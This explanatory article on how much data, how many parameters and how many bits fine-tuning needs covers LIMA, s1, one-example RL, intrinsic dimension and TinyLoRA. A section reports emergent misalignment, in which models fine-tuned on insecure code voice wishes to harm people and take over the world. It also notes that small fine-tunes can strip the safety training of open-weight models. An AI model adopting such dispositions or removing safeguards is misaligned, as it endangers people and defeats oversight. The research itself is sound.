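# How much information fine-tuning needs to change a language model's behaviour, and how model size affects it

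## What does it mean to ask how much information a fine-tune needs?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes by picking one token after another. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model to change what it does, such as making it follow instructions, keep to a house style or stop refusing certain requests. The change often takes very little training compared with the earlier training. Researchers have measured how little by counting the training examples, the values altered inside the model, and the bits needed to write the change down. These counts measure different things, and for the same fine-tune they can differ by a factor of a million or more.

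### How a model gets its behaviour

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn its input into its output. Most are in large tables called weight matrices. Model size is the number of parameters, so an "8B" model has 8 billion. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the token that came next and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

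Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which continues text of almost any kind but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training is everything a developer does afterwards to make the model an assistant or a reasoner.

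Most fine-tuning uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model is trained to reproduce given answers token by token. In RL, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A 200-token answer therefore gives the training algorithm 200 targets in SFT, but may give it only one score in RL.

### Bits and code length

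A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, so the choice carries three bits. In general, an outcome with probability p carries −log2 p bits.

Suppose a model has to label a customer's letter and gives the right label a probability of 1/8. Two people who both hold a copy of this model can use its probabilities as a codebook, with short codes for probable labels and long codes for improbable ones. To send the right label, one of them needs 3 bits. Had the model given it 1/2, one bit would have been enough; at 1/1,024 the message takes ten. For a longer text the bits add up over the tokens:

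code length = sum over all tokens of −log2 p(token, given the tokens before it)

Arithmetic coding can compress the text into a file barely longer than this sum. Training already minimises the same sum. The "loss" in a training log is its average per token, usually in nats, which use the natural logarithm (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Minimising loss is therefore the same task as compressing text, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains.

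Code length depends on both the text and the model used to encode it. A model that predicts French well can encode the same page of French in fewer bits than a model that predicts it poorly.

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit on average, but a particular label can carry far more. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them gives "yes" for the case at hand. A learner then gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so an actual "yes" carries ten bits and leaves only one possible rule. A "no", which is far more likely, would give the learner almost no information. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a case of this kind to explain how a learner can gain a lot of information from one training example.

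### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter and leaves the developer with a second model as large as the first. Much of the research on small updates uses something lighter, the LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adds to it:

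W' = W + BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The developer chooses r, which is called the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W, but it contains only r × (d_in + d_out) trainable numbers instead of d_in × d_out. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192 numbers at rank 1, compared with 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. Most implementations also multiply BA by a fixed constant, which adds no trainable parameters.

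The saving limits what the update can do. At rank 1, the adapter on a given matrix can respond to only one pattern in the input and add only one pattern to the output, with varying strength. Hu and colleagues expected this kind of restriction to do little harm because the change needed for a new task would itself involve only a few such patterns.

A model has many weight matrices, and an adapter's parameter count is the total across all of them. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B (an open model from Meta) at about 3 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, that is about 48 million bits, or 6 megabytes. Either the number of trained parameters or the number of bits needed to store them can serve as the update size.

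### Four quantities in one fine-tune

A hypothetical assistant with 8 billion parameters saw plenty of French in pretraining, but it answers English questions in English. Its developer wants it to answer everything in French, and achieves this by training a rank-1 adapter on 10,000 English questions with French answers of 200 tokens each. There are at least four reasonable ways to say how much information that took. The numbers below are invented to give a sense of scale, except where a source supplies them.

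The data supplied about 2 million bits. The answers contain 2 million tokens, and Thinking Machines give about 1 bit per token as a typical loss for language-model datasets. The total loss over the first pass through the data is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise the dataset. Nearly all of those bits record which facts came up and which of several good phrasings the writer chose, and have nothing to do with speaking French. RL would have supplied far fewer bits, because scoring 10,000 answers as "French" or "not French" gives at most 10,000 bits. If the model never answered in French, all the scores would be the same and would give no information.

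The adapter could store about 6 million bits. It has 3 million parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimate in *Physics of Language Models* that language models hold 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. This assumes that their estimate for whole models also applies to adapters. By the same estimate, full fine-tuning could have stored 16 billion bits. Both figures are capacities, which don't depend on how much information fine-tuning actually stores.

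The model absorbed far less, perhaps 100 bits. Before training, it gave a French opening a probability of about one in a thousand, so encoding the first French answer took about 10 more bits than it would with the finished model. The extra bits all came from the opening, because once a few French words are in place, this model needs no more bits than usual to encode the rest. If the excess falls evenly from 10 bits to zero over the first 20 examples, it adds up to about 100 bits, and the other 9,980 examples contribute nothing to the habit. Excess description length (EDL), which Donoway and colleagues define from a model's losses, is a formal version of this sum. It counts only what carries over to new cases. If the labels had been 10,000 coin flips, the data would have supplied 10,000 bits and the model might have memorised them all, but the EDL would still be zero.

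The figure of 100 also depends on the training method. It would be 10 bits for a learner that drew the right conclusion from the first example. Ordinary training moves in small steps, and the delay raises the figure. A real model would also pick up the tone and typical length of the answers, which would raise it further.

The minimum information needed is smaller still. The developer could have put the words "Answer in French" in front of every question. Not counting the line of code that inserts them, those 16 characters take 128 bits as plain text, and probably a few dozen bits when compressed using the model's own predictions. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define this minimum in general as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model's weights. No procedure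 can compute that length exactly, so every figure for it is an upper bound.

| Quantity | Bits in the French example | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the data | 2,000,000 | the dataset and the starting model |
| Storable in a rank-1 adapter | 6,000,000 | the number of trained parameters |
| Storable in all parameters | 16,000,000,000 | the same |
| Absorbed by the model | about 100 | the data, the starting model and the training method |
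| Least that would suffice | at most a few dozen | the starting model and the target score |

If a fine-tune works with 10,000 examples or 3 million parameters, that sets an upper limit on how much information the task needs, but the task may need less. The compressed dataset, including the questions, forms a program that turns the old model into the new one when combined with a training script. The adapter file is another such program, so the shortest one can be no longer than either. A failure with fewer examples or parameters is weaker evidence, because a better method might have succeeded. The absorbed bits are harder to place in this ordering, because EDL counts the surprise in the answers but does not count the questions.

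### Elicitation and teaching

The numbers in the example are small because the model is assumed to know French already. Suppose instead that its pretraining text contained no French. The model would then predict every token of the same 10,000 answers poorly. If the answers took 6 bits per token to encode on the first pass and still took 3 with the finished model, the file would supply 12 million bits and the model would absorb 6 million, as much as the rank-1 adapter could hold by the estimate above. Its French would probably still be bad. The instruction "Answer in French" would have no effect.

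Elicitation is training that brings out an ability or behaviour the model already has, while teaching is training that gives it an ability it lacked. Elicitation should need few bits because it only has to select from what the model can already do. Selecting one of a thousand equally likely abilities or behaviours takes about 10 bits, however complicated the selected one is, whereas teaching also has to supply the content.

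The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The assistant with latent French and the one with no French both answer English questions in English, and both improve on French answers with training. *Bits That Count*, a paper on measuring these regimes with EDL, proposes to separate them by how much generalisable information the model takes in. This is useful but could be circular. If "elicitation" simply meant a fine-tune that needed few bits, the claim that elicitation needs few bits would be true by definition. The definitions above do not mention amounts, so the claim can turn out false. Testing it requires cases where someone knows on other grounds whether the model had the ability before training, ideally because they put it there.

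Many fine-tunes also teach more than one thing. A model trained on mathematics problems may learn the expected answer format within a few examples but learn the mathematics slowly or not at all. Donoway and colleagues warn that scoring the two together can hide this difference.

### Why the amount matters

Cost is the most immediate reason to ask how much information a fine-tune needs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nearly everyone who wants a model to behave differently starts from an existing one. If the change is small, the update can be small too, which saves storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted copies of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, would take up about 35 terabytes as full models, but 354 gigabytes as one model with 100 adapters. The saving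 in computation is more modest. Thinking Machines calculates that training with LoRA, Hu and colleagues' adapter method, still needs slightly more than two-thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning per pass. A change that takes few bits to describe can also be hard to find, just as a password of a few dozen bits can take years to guess.

The question also matters for evaluation. A developer or regulator who tests a model for dangerous abilities sees only what it does under the test's conditions. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have repeatedly drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. A model's failure on a test is much more reassuring if success would take millions of bits of new content than if a handful of examples would be enough.

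The stakes are highest for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and fine-tune them unobserved, and their developers cannot recall them. Some developers therefore try to build safeguards that resist further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim as making removal "more comparable to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning". An attacker would then have to teach the model an ability instead of eliciting one it already has. If a safeguard only suppresses an ability, the ability remains intact in the weights and an attacker can still elicit it.

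## How few training examples are enough?

The number of training examples is the easiest of these quantities to count and the one researchers report most often. Around 1,000 good examples can turn a base model into a usable assistant. In competition mathematics, two teams got large gains from about 1,000 examples, and a third got large gains from a single problem. In other mathematics experiments, scores were still rising at the largest dataset tried. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments started from different models and measured different things.

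### A thousand examples for an assistant

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. They drew 750 of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They trained the model for 15 passes through the data (epochs) and picked the final version by hand from those saved between the fifth and the tenth.

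Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. In 43% of cases, they rated LIMA's answer at least as good as that of GPT-4, the strongest model at the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly determines the format of its answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the hypothesis leaves terms such as "knowledge" undefined.

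Two smaller tests supported the same conclusion. LIMA's training data contained only single exchanges, and in ten trial conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained it, the model failed on 1 of 46. In the second test, training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times more examples from the same source did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave its answers, but using more varied prompts and better-written training answers did.

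All of these tests measured how good an answer looked to a reader or another model, and none used hard problems with a checkable answer.

### Long reasoning from 800 to 1,000 examples

Two papers from early 2025 did use such problems. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already post-trained. They tested the result on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

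In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train a model on 817 problems with long worked solutions, some written by stronger reasoning models. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. When they instead trained the same model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public collection, accuracy fell to 6.5%. With 114,000 examples from another collection, OpenThoughts, it reached 50.2%.

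Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a model for five epochs on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised accuracy from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on the full pool of 59,029 questions, from which they had picked the 1,000, gave 53.3%. The model trained on 1,000 questions reached 56.7% when they made it reason longer by inserting "Wait" where it would have stopped.

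The gains over the starting model are large enough to be credible, but comparisons between datasets are less reliable. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference between the full pool and the chosen 1,000 ran from −13 to +20 points. The two papers also report different scores for the starting model, 16.5% in one and 26.7% in the other.

Careful selection probably helped. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and removed those that other models could solve too easily. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 questions picked at random from their pool, it scored 36.7%, compared with 50.0% for the carefully selected questions, though that difference is only four test problems.

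The starting model mattered much more. Ye and colleagues also trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on their 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model, but its pretraining data were poorer, particularly in mathematics and code. They argue that a small dataset is enough when the model already has the relevant knowledge. If so, the 817 examples elicited mathematics the newer model already knew, and we can infer little from that number about how many examples it would take to teach the mathematics.

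### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Reinforcement learning (RL) can work with even fewer examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on one word problem about wind pressure on a sail. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems raised it to 75.2%.

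At each training step, the model wrote 1,024 answers to the one problem. An answer scored 1 if its final number matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. The best result came after 1,860 steps and about 1.9 million answers. The model was already solving the sail problem almost every time before step 100, but its accuracy on other problems kept rising slowly. By the end, its reasoning on the sail problem had degenerated into gibberish in several languages, while its answers to test problems remained readable.

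Wang and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Reward only | 71.8% |
| No reward, only a term that encourages varied output | 63.4% |
| Both, with a wrong answer key the model sometimes produces (4) | 57.0% |
| Both, with an absurd answer key (929725) | 64.4% |
| Both, with the original answer key (12.8) | 74.8% |

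So the model could gain more than 25 points without any useful information about the right answer. Wang and colleagues found that fixing the format of the model's answers may account for much of the gain from some problems and from the full set of 1,209. The sail problem brought a clear improvement beyond what came from fixing the format.

The effect also varies with the model. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the same Qwen model, training on one problem raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 22.4% to 40.2%, compared with 42.8% for training on all 1,209. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one problem raised the average from 17.5% to only 19.0%, and the full set raised it to only 19.8%. The large gains all come from Qwen models, whose earlier training data may have included some of the test problems.

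*One Sample to Rule Them All*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that RL on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. Training on a synthetic problem built to combine several subjects worked better than training on any natural problem or on larger datasets.

### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found no such plateau. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for three epochs on datasets of 100 to 10,000 examples. The tasks were mathematics, coding, following instructions and answering questions that require several facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

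P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, every doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. A model at 40% would need twice the data to reach 46%, and four times the data to reach 53%. The law has to fail eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it held over the range tested.

They also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes in mathematics and in the multi-fact questions. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size.

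One of their comparisons helps explain why LIMA seemed to need no more than 1,000 examples. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. On a test of such problems, the LIMA copy solved 14.7% and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers to the mathematics copy's on the same problems in 84.4% of cases. If a test rewards style, scores will level off early as training examples are added, because a model needs few examples to learn style.

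The results of LIMO and s1 are compatible with this. Raghavendra and colleagues used base models because developers have probably already trained their instruction-following models on such tasks. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is an instruction-following model, so its earlier post-training may have included some of the examples it needed. It is also unclear whether 1,000 examples are enough to get the full benefit of SFT for a 32-billion-parameter model. Muennighoff and colleagues list a DeepSeek model of that size, trained on 800,000 examples, which scored 72.6% on the same AIME problems in one evaluation and 58.3% in another. The first score would mean that more data helps substantially, and the second that it barely helps.

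### Examples that change behaviour

A few thousand examples of one narrow fault can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Its answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code began to express a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

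Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code, using a LoRA adapter, and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of two runs. Three others became misaligned in one run.

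The wider change also came later than the narrow one. In the runs where it occurred, the models had acquired on average 93% of the insecure-coding skill before their other answers became measurably worse. At 128 examples per training step, the last unaffected checkpoint came after between 1,000 and 4,600 examples, depending on the model and the run.

Smaller models are more susceptible to other data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, produced the effect in models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations as well as insecure code. The form of the data mattered as much as the content. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the substance reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work by Chua and colleagues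 in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical data gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, but an 8-billion-parameter one did so no more than 9% of the time.

Nobody has established a minimum number of examples for emergent misalignment, and there may be no single number. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) shows that removing 20% of the bad examples can lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples are removed. The answer also depends on how misalignment is tested. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless data appeared aligned on standard questions, whatever the mixture. It gave misaligned answers when given a system prompt about coding, and did so more often when the share of insecure code was larger.

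It is also hard to say how many examples are needed to reverse the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of aligned examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but the result depended heavily on superficial properties of the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares 13 datasets and requires each to have at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak effect is less likely to reflect a shortage of data. More generally, fine-tuning on a small dataset can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless.

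For a simple behaviour that the developer chooses, 1,000 examples are enough. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 question-and-answer pairs for each of several behaviours, such as naming the eagle as a favourite animal or showing interest in chemistry. Qwen3.5-9B showed the trained behaviour in every test answer for six behaviours of this kind. A much smaller set might also have worked, but every set in the paper had 1,000 pairs.

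Hahm and colleagues also produced behaviours that the fine-tuning data contained no examples of, but only because earlier training had linked them to behaviours the data did cover. They first trained models on 1,000 documents about a fictional character who loves both owls and acacia trees, mixed with ordinary web text. The documents alone did not change the models' stated preferences. Fine-tuning on the owl pairs then made the models prefer acacias as well, although the pairs did not cover trees. Across three such characters and two models, the behaviour missing from the fine-tuning data appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It never appeared in models that had not been trained on the documents.

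### Why an example is a poor unit

Examples differ greatly in length. The 1,000 examples in s1 contain 4.7 million tokens, or about 4,700 each, while LIMA's contain about 750 each. At Thinking Machines' typical loss of 1 bit per token, the conversion for s1 is:

1,000 examples × 4,700 tokens × 1 bit = 4.7 million bits

That is about 590 kilobytes, six times LIMA's 750,000 bits for the same number of examples. The real figure for s1 may be lower, because language models can often easily predict text written by another model. Either way, the figure measures only the information supplied by the data.

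The same conversion gives a very different result for the sail problem. A script computed all 1.9 million scores from a single answer key, 12.8, so together they supply no more information than the key does, far less than one bit per score. (The key was slightly wrong; the correct answer is 12.7.) The untrained model already gave 12.8 in 6.3% of its attempts, so the key carries −log2(0.063), or about 4 bits. The text of the question adds perhaps a few hundred bits. The rest of the improvement came from the model's own attempts and a lot of computation.

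| Experiment | Different examples | Answers used in training | Bits supplied, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA (Zhou and colleagues) | 1,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 | 750,000 |
| s1 (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,700,000 |
| One-example RL (Wang and colleagues) | 1 | 1,900,000 | a few hundred |

The second and third columns differ because training repeats the same data. The extra passes add no new information, but they can change the model a lot.

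The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, can also make a difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its previous value and trained on the same insecure code. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding performance. The training loss a model reaches may be a better guide than the number of examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower loss.

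Results also depend on the quality of the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues later replaced the reasoning in their 1,000 examples with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and kept the same questions. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

The number of examples also leaves out the work of selecting them. There are about 2^7,300 ways to choose 1,000 questions from 59,029, so the choice could carry at most about 7,300 bits, compared with 4.7 million in the text. But to make that choice, two models had to attempt the questions and a third had to grade their answers. Wang and colleagues found the sail problem by first training on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps, then ranking them by how much the model's success rate on each varied. In their case this effort was largely unnecessary, because almost any problem the model could sometimes solve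 gave a gain of around 30 points.

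## How few parameters have to change?

The number of trained parameters measures the size of the finished update, regardless of how many examples went into it or how often training repeated them. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, and other methods train far fewer. On some tasks, training a few hundred parameters gives most of the benefit of full fine-tuning. In one experiment, training just 13 parameters raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 15 percentage points, although much of that gain may come from the way the model laid out its answers.

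### Training in a random subspace

The idea behind these experiments is older than today's language models. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wanted to know how many parameters a neural network needs for a problem, as opposed to how many it happens to have. They kept the network at full size but restricted the ways in which training could change it:

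θ = θ₀ + Pv

Here θ is the list of all D parameters and θ₀ holds their starting values. The list v has only d numbers, where d is much smaller than D, and P is a fixed table of random numbers with D rows and d columns. Training adjusts only v, which starts at all zeros so that θ starts at θ₀. Changing one entry of v shifts all D parameters, each by a fixed random multiple of that change. If d is 2, θ can move only within a randomly oriented plane through θ₀.

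Li and colleagues then repeated the training with larger and larger d until the network did well enough. They defined the intrinsic dimension of the problem as the smallest d that works.

Their toy example shows why a random subspace can contain a good solution. A list of 1,000 numbers has to meet ten conditions: the first hundred numbers must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. Each condition removes one degree of freedom, so the solutions form a flat space of 990 dimensions. A random subspace with ten or more dimensions will almost certainly intersect that space, and one with nine or fewer will almost certainly miss it. Similarly, in three-dimensional space a random plane and a random line almost always cross, but two random lines almost never do. The intrinsic dimension in the example is therefore 10, the number of conditions. In real networks the solutions form curved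 sets, so an intersection is not guaranteed and the measured d is only an estimate.

"Well enough" also needs a definition. Li and colleagues found that requiring the full score of an ordinary network gave erratic results, because performance changes so slowly near the top that a little noise can greatly change the number of parameters that seem to be needed. They therefore required only 90% of the full score. By that standard, a network with 199,210 parameters that recognises handwritten digits needed about 750 trained numbers, or 0.4% of the total. Balancing a pole on a moving cart took about a hundredth as many.

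Ninety per cent accuracy is easy to reach in digit recognition, and a very small network trained in the ordinary way might have reached it too. Li and colleagues checked this by training 1,000 small networks directly. Those of the same simple type consistently needed more parameters to reach the same accuracy, so using a random subspace did reduce the number of parameters needed.

### From small networks to language models

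Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The formula stays the same, but θ₀ now holds the pretrained weights instead of random starting values, and v describes the fine-tune.

For RoBERTa-Large, a text-analysis model with about 355 million parameters, the table P would fill 1.42 terabytes at d = 1,000. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used a chain of simpler operations (random sign flips, a shuffle, random scaling and a fixed mixing step) that has much the same effect without storing the table. They also used a few of the d numbers to scale the change to each layer, so that training could concentrate on the layers that mattered most for the task.

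RoBERTa-Large needed 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of its full score on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. On QQP, a similar test for pairs of questions, it needed 774. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP. At 32 bits each, 207 numbers take up 828 bytes.

Pretraining seems to make this possible. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily during pretraining, even though the model never saw the data for those tasks. It was lower for the easier tasks throughout. They describe pretraining as learning to compress tasks, so that each one takes less information to specify.

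The 90% rule exaggerates how much a small update achieves, though. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the target is 76.5%. On a yes-or-no task where guessing already gives 50%, a model that reaches 76.5% has made only about three-quarters of the improvement. A model that starts out good enough would pass with no training at all. Later work mostly uses the gap recovered instead, which takes the starting score into account:

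gap recovered = (score with the small update − starting score) / (score with full fine-tuning − starting score)

### A handful of randomly chosen parameters

Training only a few parameters can also work without a random projection. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained only randomly chosen parameters. With 10 to 100 of them, they recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. They report the same pattern across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including in reasoning models and when models had more computation to spend on each answer.

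A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the gap recovered. If the horizontal axis is the logarithm of the number n, the curve has the form

gap recovered = 1 / (1 + (n₅₀ / n)^k)

where n₅₀ is the number that recovers half the gap and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose that on some task 100 parameters recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%. Then k is about 0.64, and the same curve gives 19% for 10 parameters and 81% for 1,000. Getting to 99% would take about 130,000. Those last four percentage points need about 120,000 extra parameters, 12 times as many as the first 95 points together, so a figure for "how few" means little unless it comes with the share of the gap.

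Donoway, Joren and their co-authors explain the curve with a simplified picture in which each trained parameter helps encode a route to knowledge the model already has. Training more parameters allows a more exact route. No route leads to knowledge the model lacks, so they think the relation could help distinguish eliciting existing knowledge from teaching new knowledge.

These counts are upper bounds, because parameters picked at random are unlikely to be the best ones. The counts also depend on the training. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a random 3–25% of an adapter's parameters to find behaviours that models show only in unusual contexts. Models learned nothing if the share was too small. According to *Bits That Count*, the amount of data and the number of parameters together predict when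 a small adapter will do worse than full fine-tuning.

### Shrinking an adapter to 13 numbers

The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter has rank 1, which in a large model still means training millions of parameters. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that a rank-1 adapter is enough to substantially improve the reasoning of 32-billion-parameter models.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed that floor with a method they call TinyLoRA. It builds on an earlier variant, LoRA-XS, which takes its fixed parts from the model's own weights. Any weight matrix W is a sum of patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest. It puts their output directions in a matrix U, their strengths in Σ and their input directions in V, and changes W like this:

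W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

Only R is trainable, and it has r rows and r columns. It can strengthen or weaken one of these patterns, or connect the input side of one to the output side of another. At r = 1, R is a single number, so there is one trainable parameter per adapted weight matrix. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so the minimum is 560 trainable parameters.

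TinyLoRA goes further by building R from fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u, each with r rows and r columns:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Training adjusts only the u numbers in v. Several weight matrices can share the same v, and if all of them do, the whole model has only u trained numbers, where u can be 1. The change to W is proportional to v, so this is the 2018 formula with a random subspace aligned with the strongest patterns in the model's weights.

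Morris and colleagues used r = 2. Larger values gave worse results, which they think is because a more complicated fixed part makes v harder to optimise. They also found that giving every matrix its own number works better than giving groups of matrices a longer shared list. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in their main experiment, has 28 layers and therefore 196 adapted matrices. If up to 16 matrices share each number, the total is 13, which would explain the unusual figure. Each trained number would then scale a fixed random change in up to 16 matrices at once.

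They trained the model with RL on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school mathematics problems, and rewarded it only when its final answer matched the answer key. Accuracy rose from 76% to about 80% with one trained number, 91% with 13 and 95% with 120. SFT improved accuracy much less with updates of the same size. At 16 bits per number, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

In a second experiment, they trained on 8,523 harder problems and used six tests:

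| Test | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| MATH500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7% | 27.1% | 37.1% | 38.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Average | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

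An update of 13 numbers recovered 66% of the gap on average, and one of 196 recovered 87%. With 13 numbers, the model recovered about three-quarters of the gap on MATH500 but only 11% on Minerva Math, which has university-level problems. Nearly all the improvement on Minerva Math came between 49 and 196 numbers, since an update of 49 did no better than one of 13.

### How much of the gain is answer format?

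Before fine-tuning, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in the table but 76% in the first experiment. Training thirteen parameters raised it to about the same score in both, 91.8% and 91%, so the gain is either less than 4 points or 15, depending on the set-up. If both starting scores belong to the same model, about 12 of the 15 points come from problems it could already solve under other test conditions.

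Answer format is the most likely reason. An automatic grader can mark a correct solution wrong because the final number is in the wrong place or the answer ran past the length limit. RL with a reward for exact matches would correct both problems quickly, and that should take very little information.

Other scores in the same paper also look too low to reflect mathematical ability. Before training, a Qwen model of the same size that specialises in mathematics scores 65.5% on the school problems in GSM8K and 63.6% on the competition problems in MATH500. A model that solves nearly two-thirds of the competition problems ought to do much better on the school problems. After 392 numbers are trained, it scores 86.0% on GSM8K. The 3-billion-parameter general model starts at 76.0% on GSM8K in one experiment and below 60% in another.

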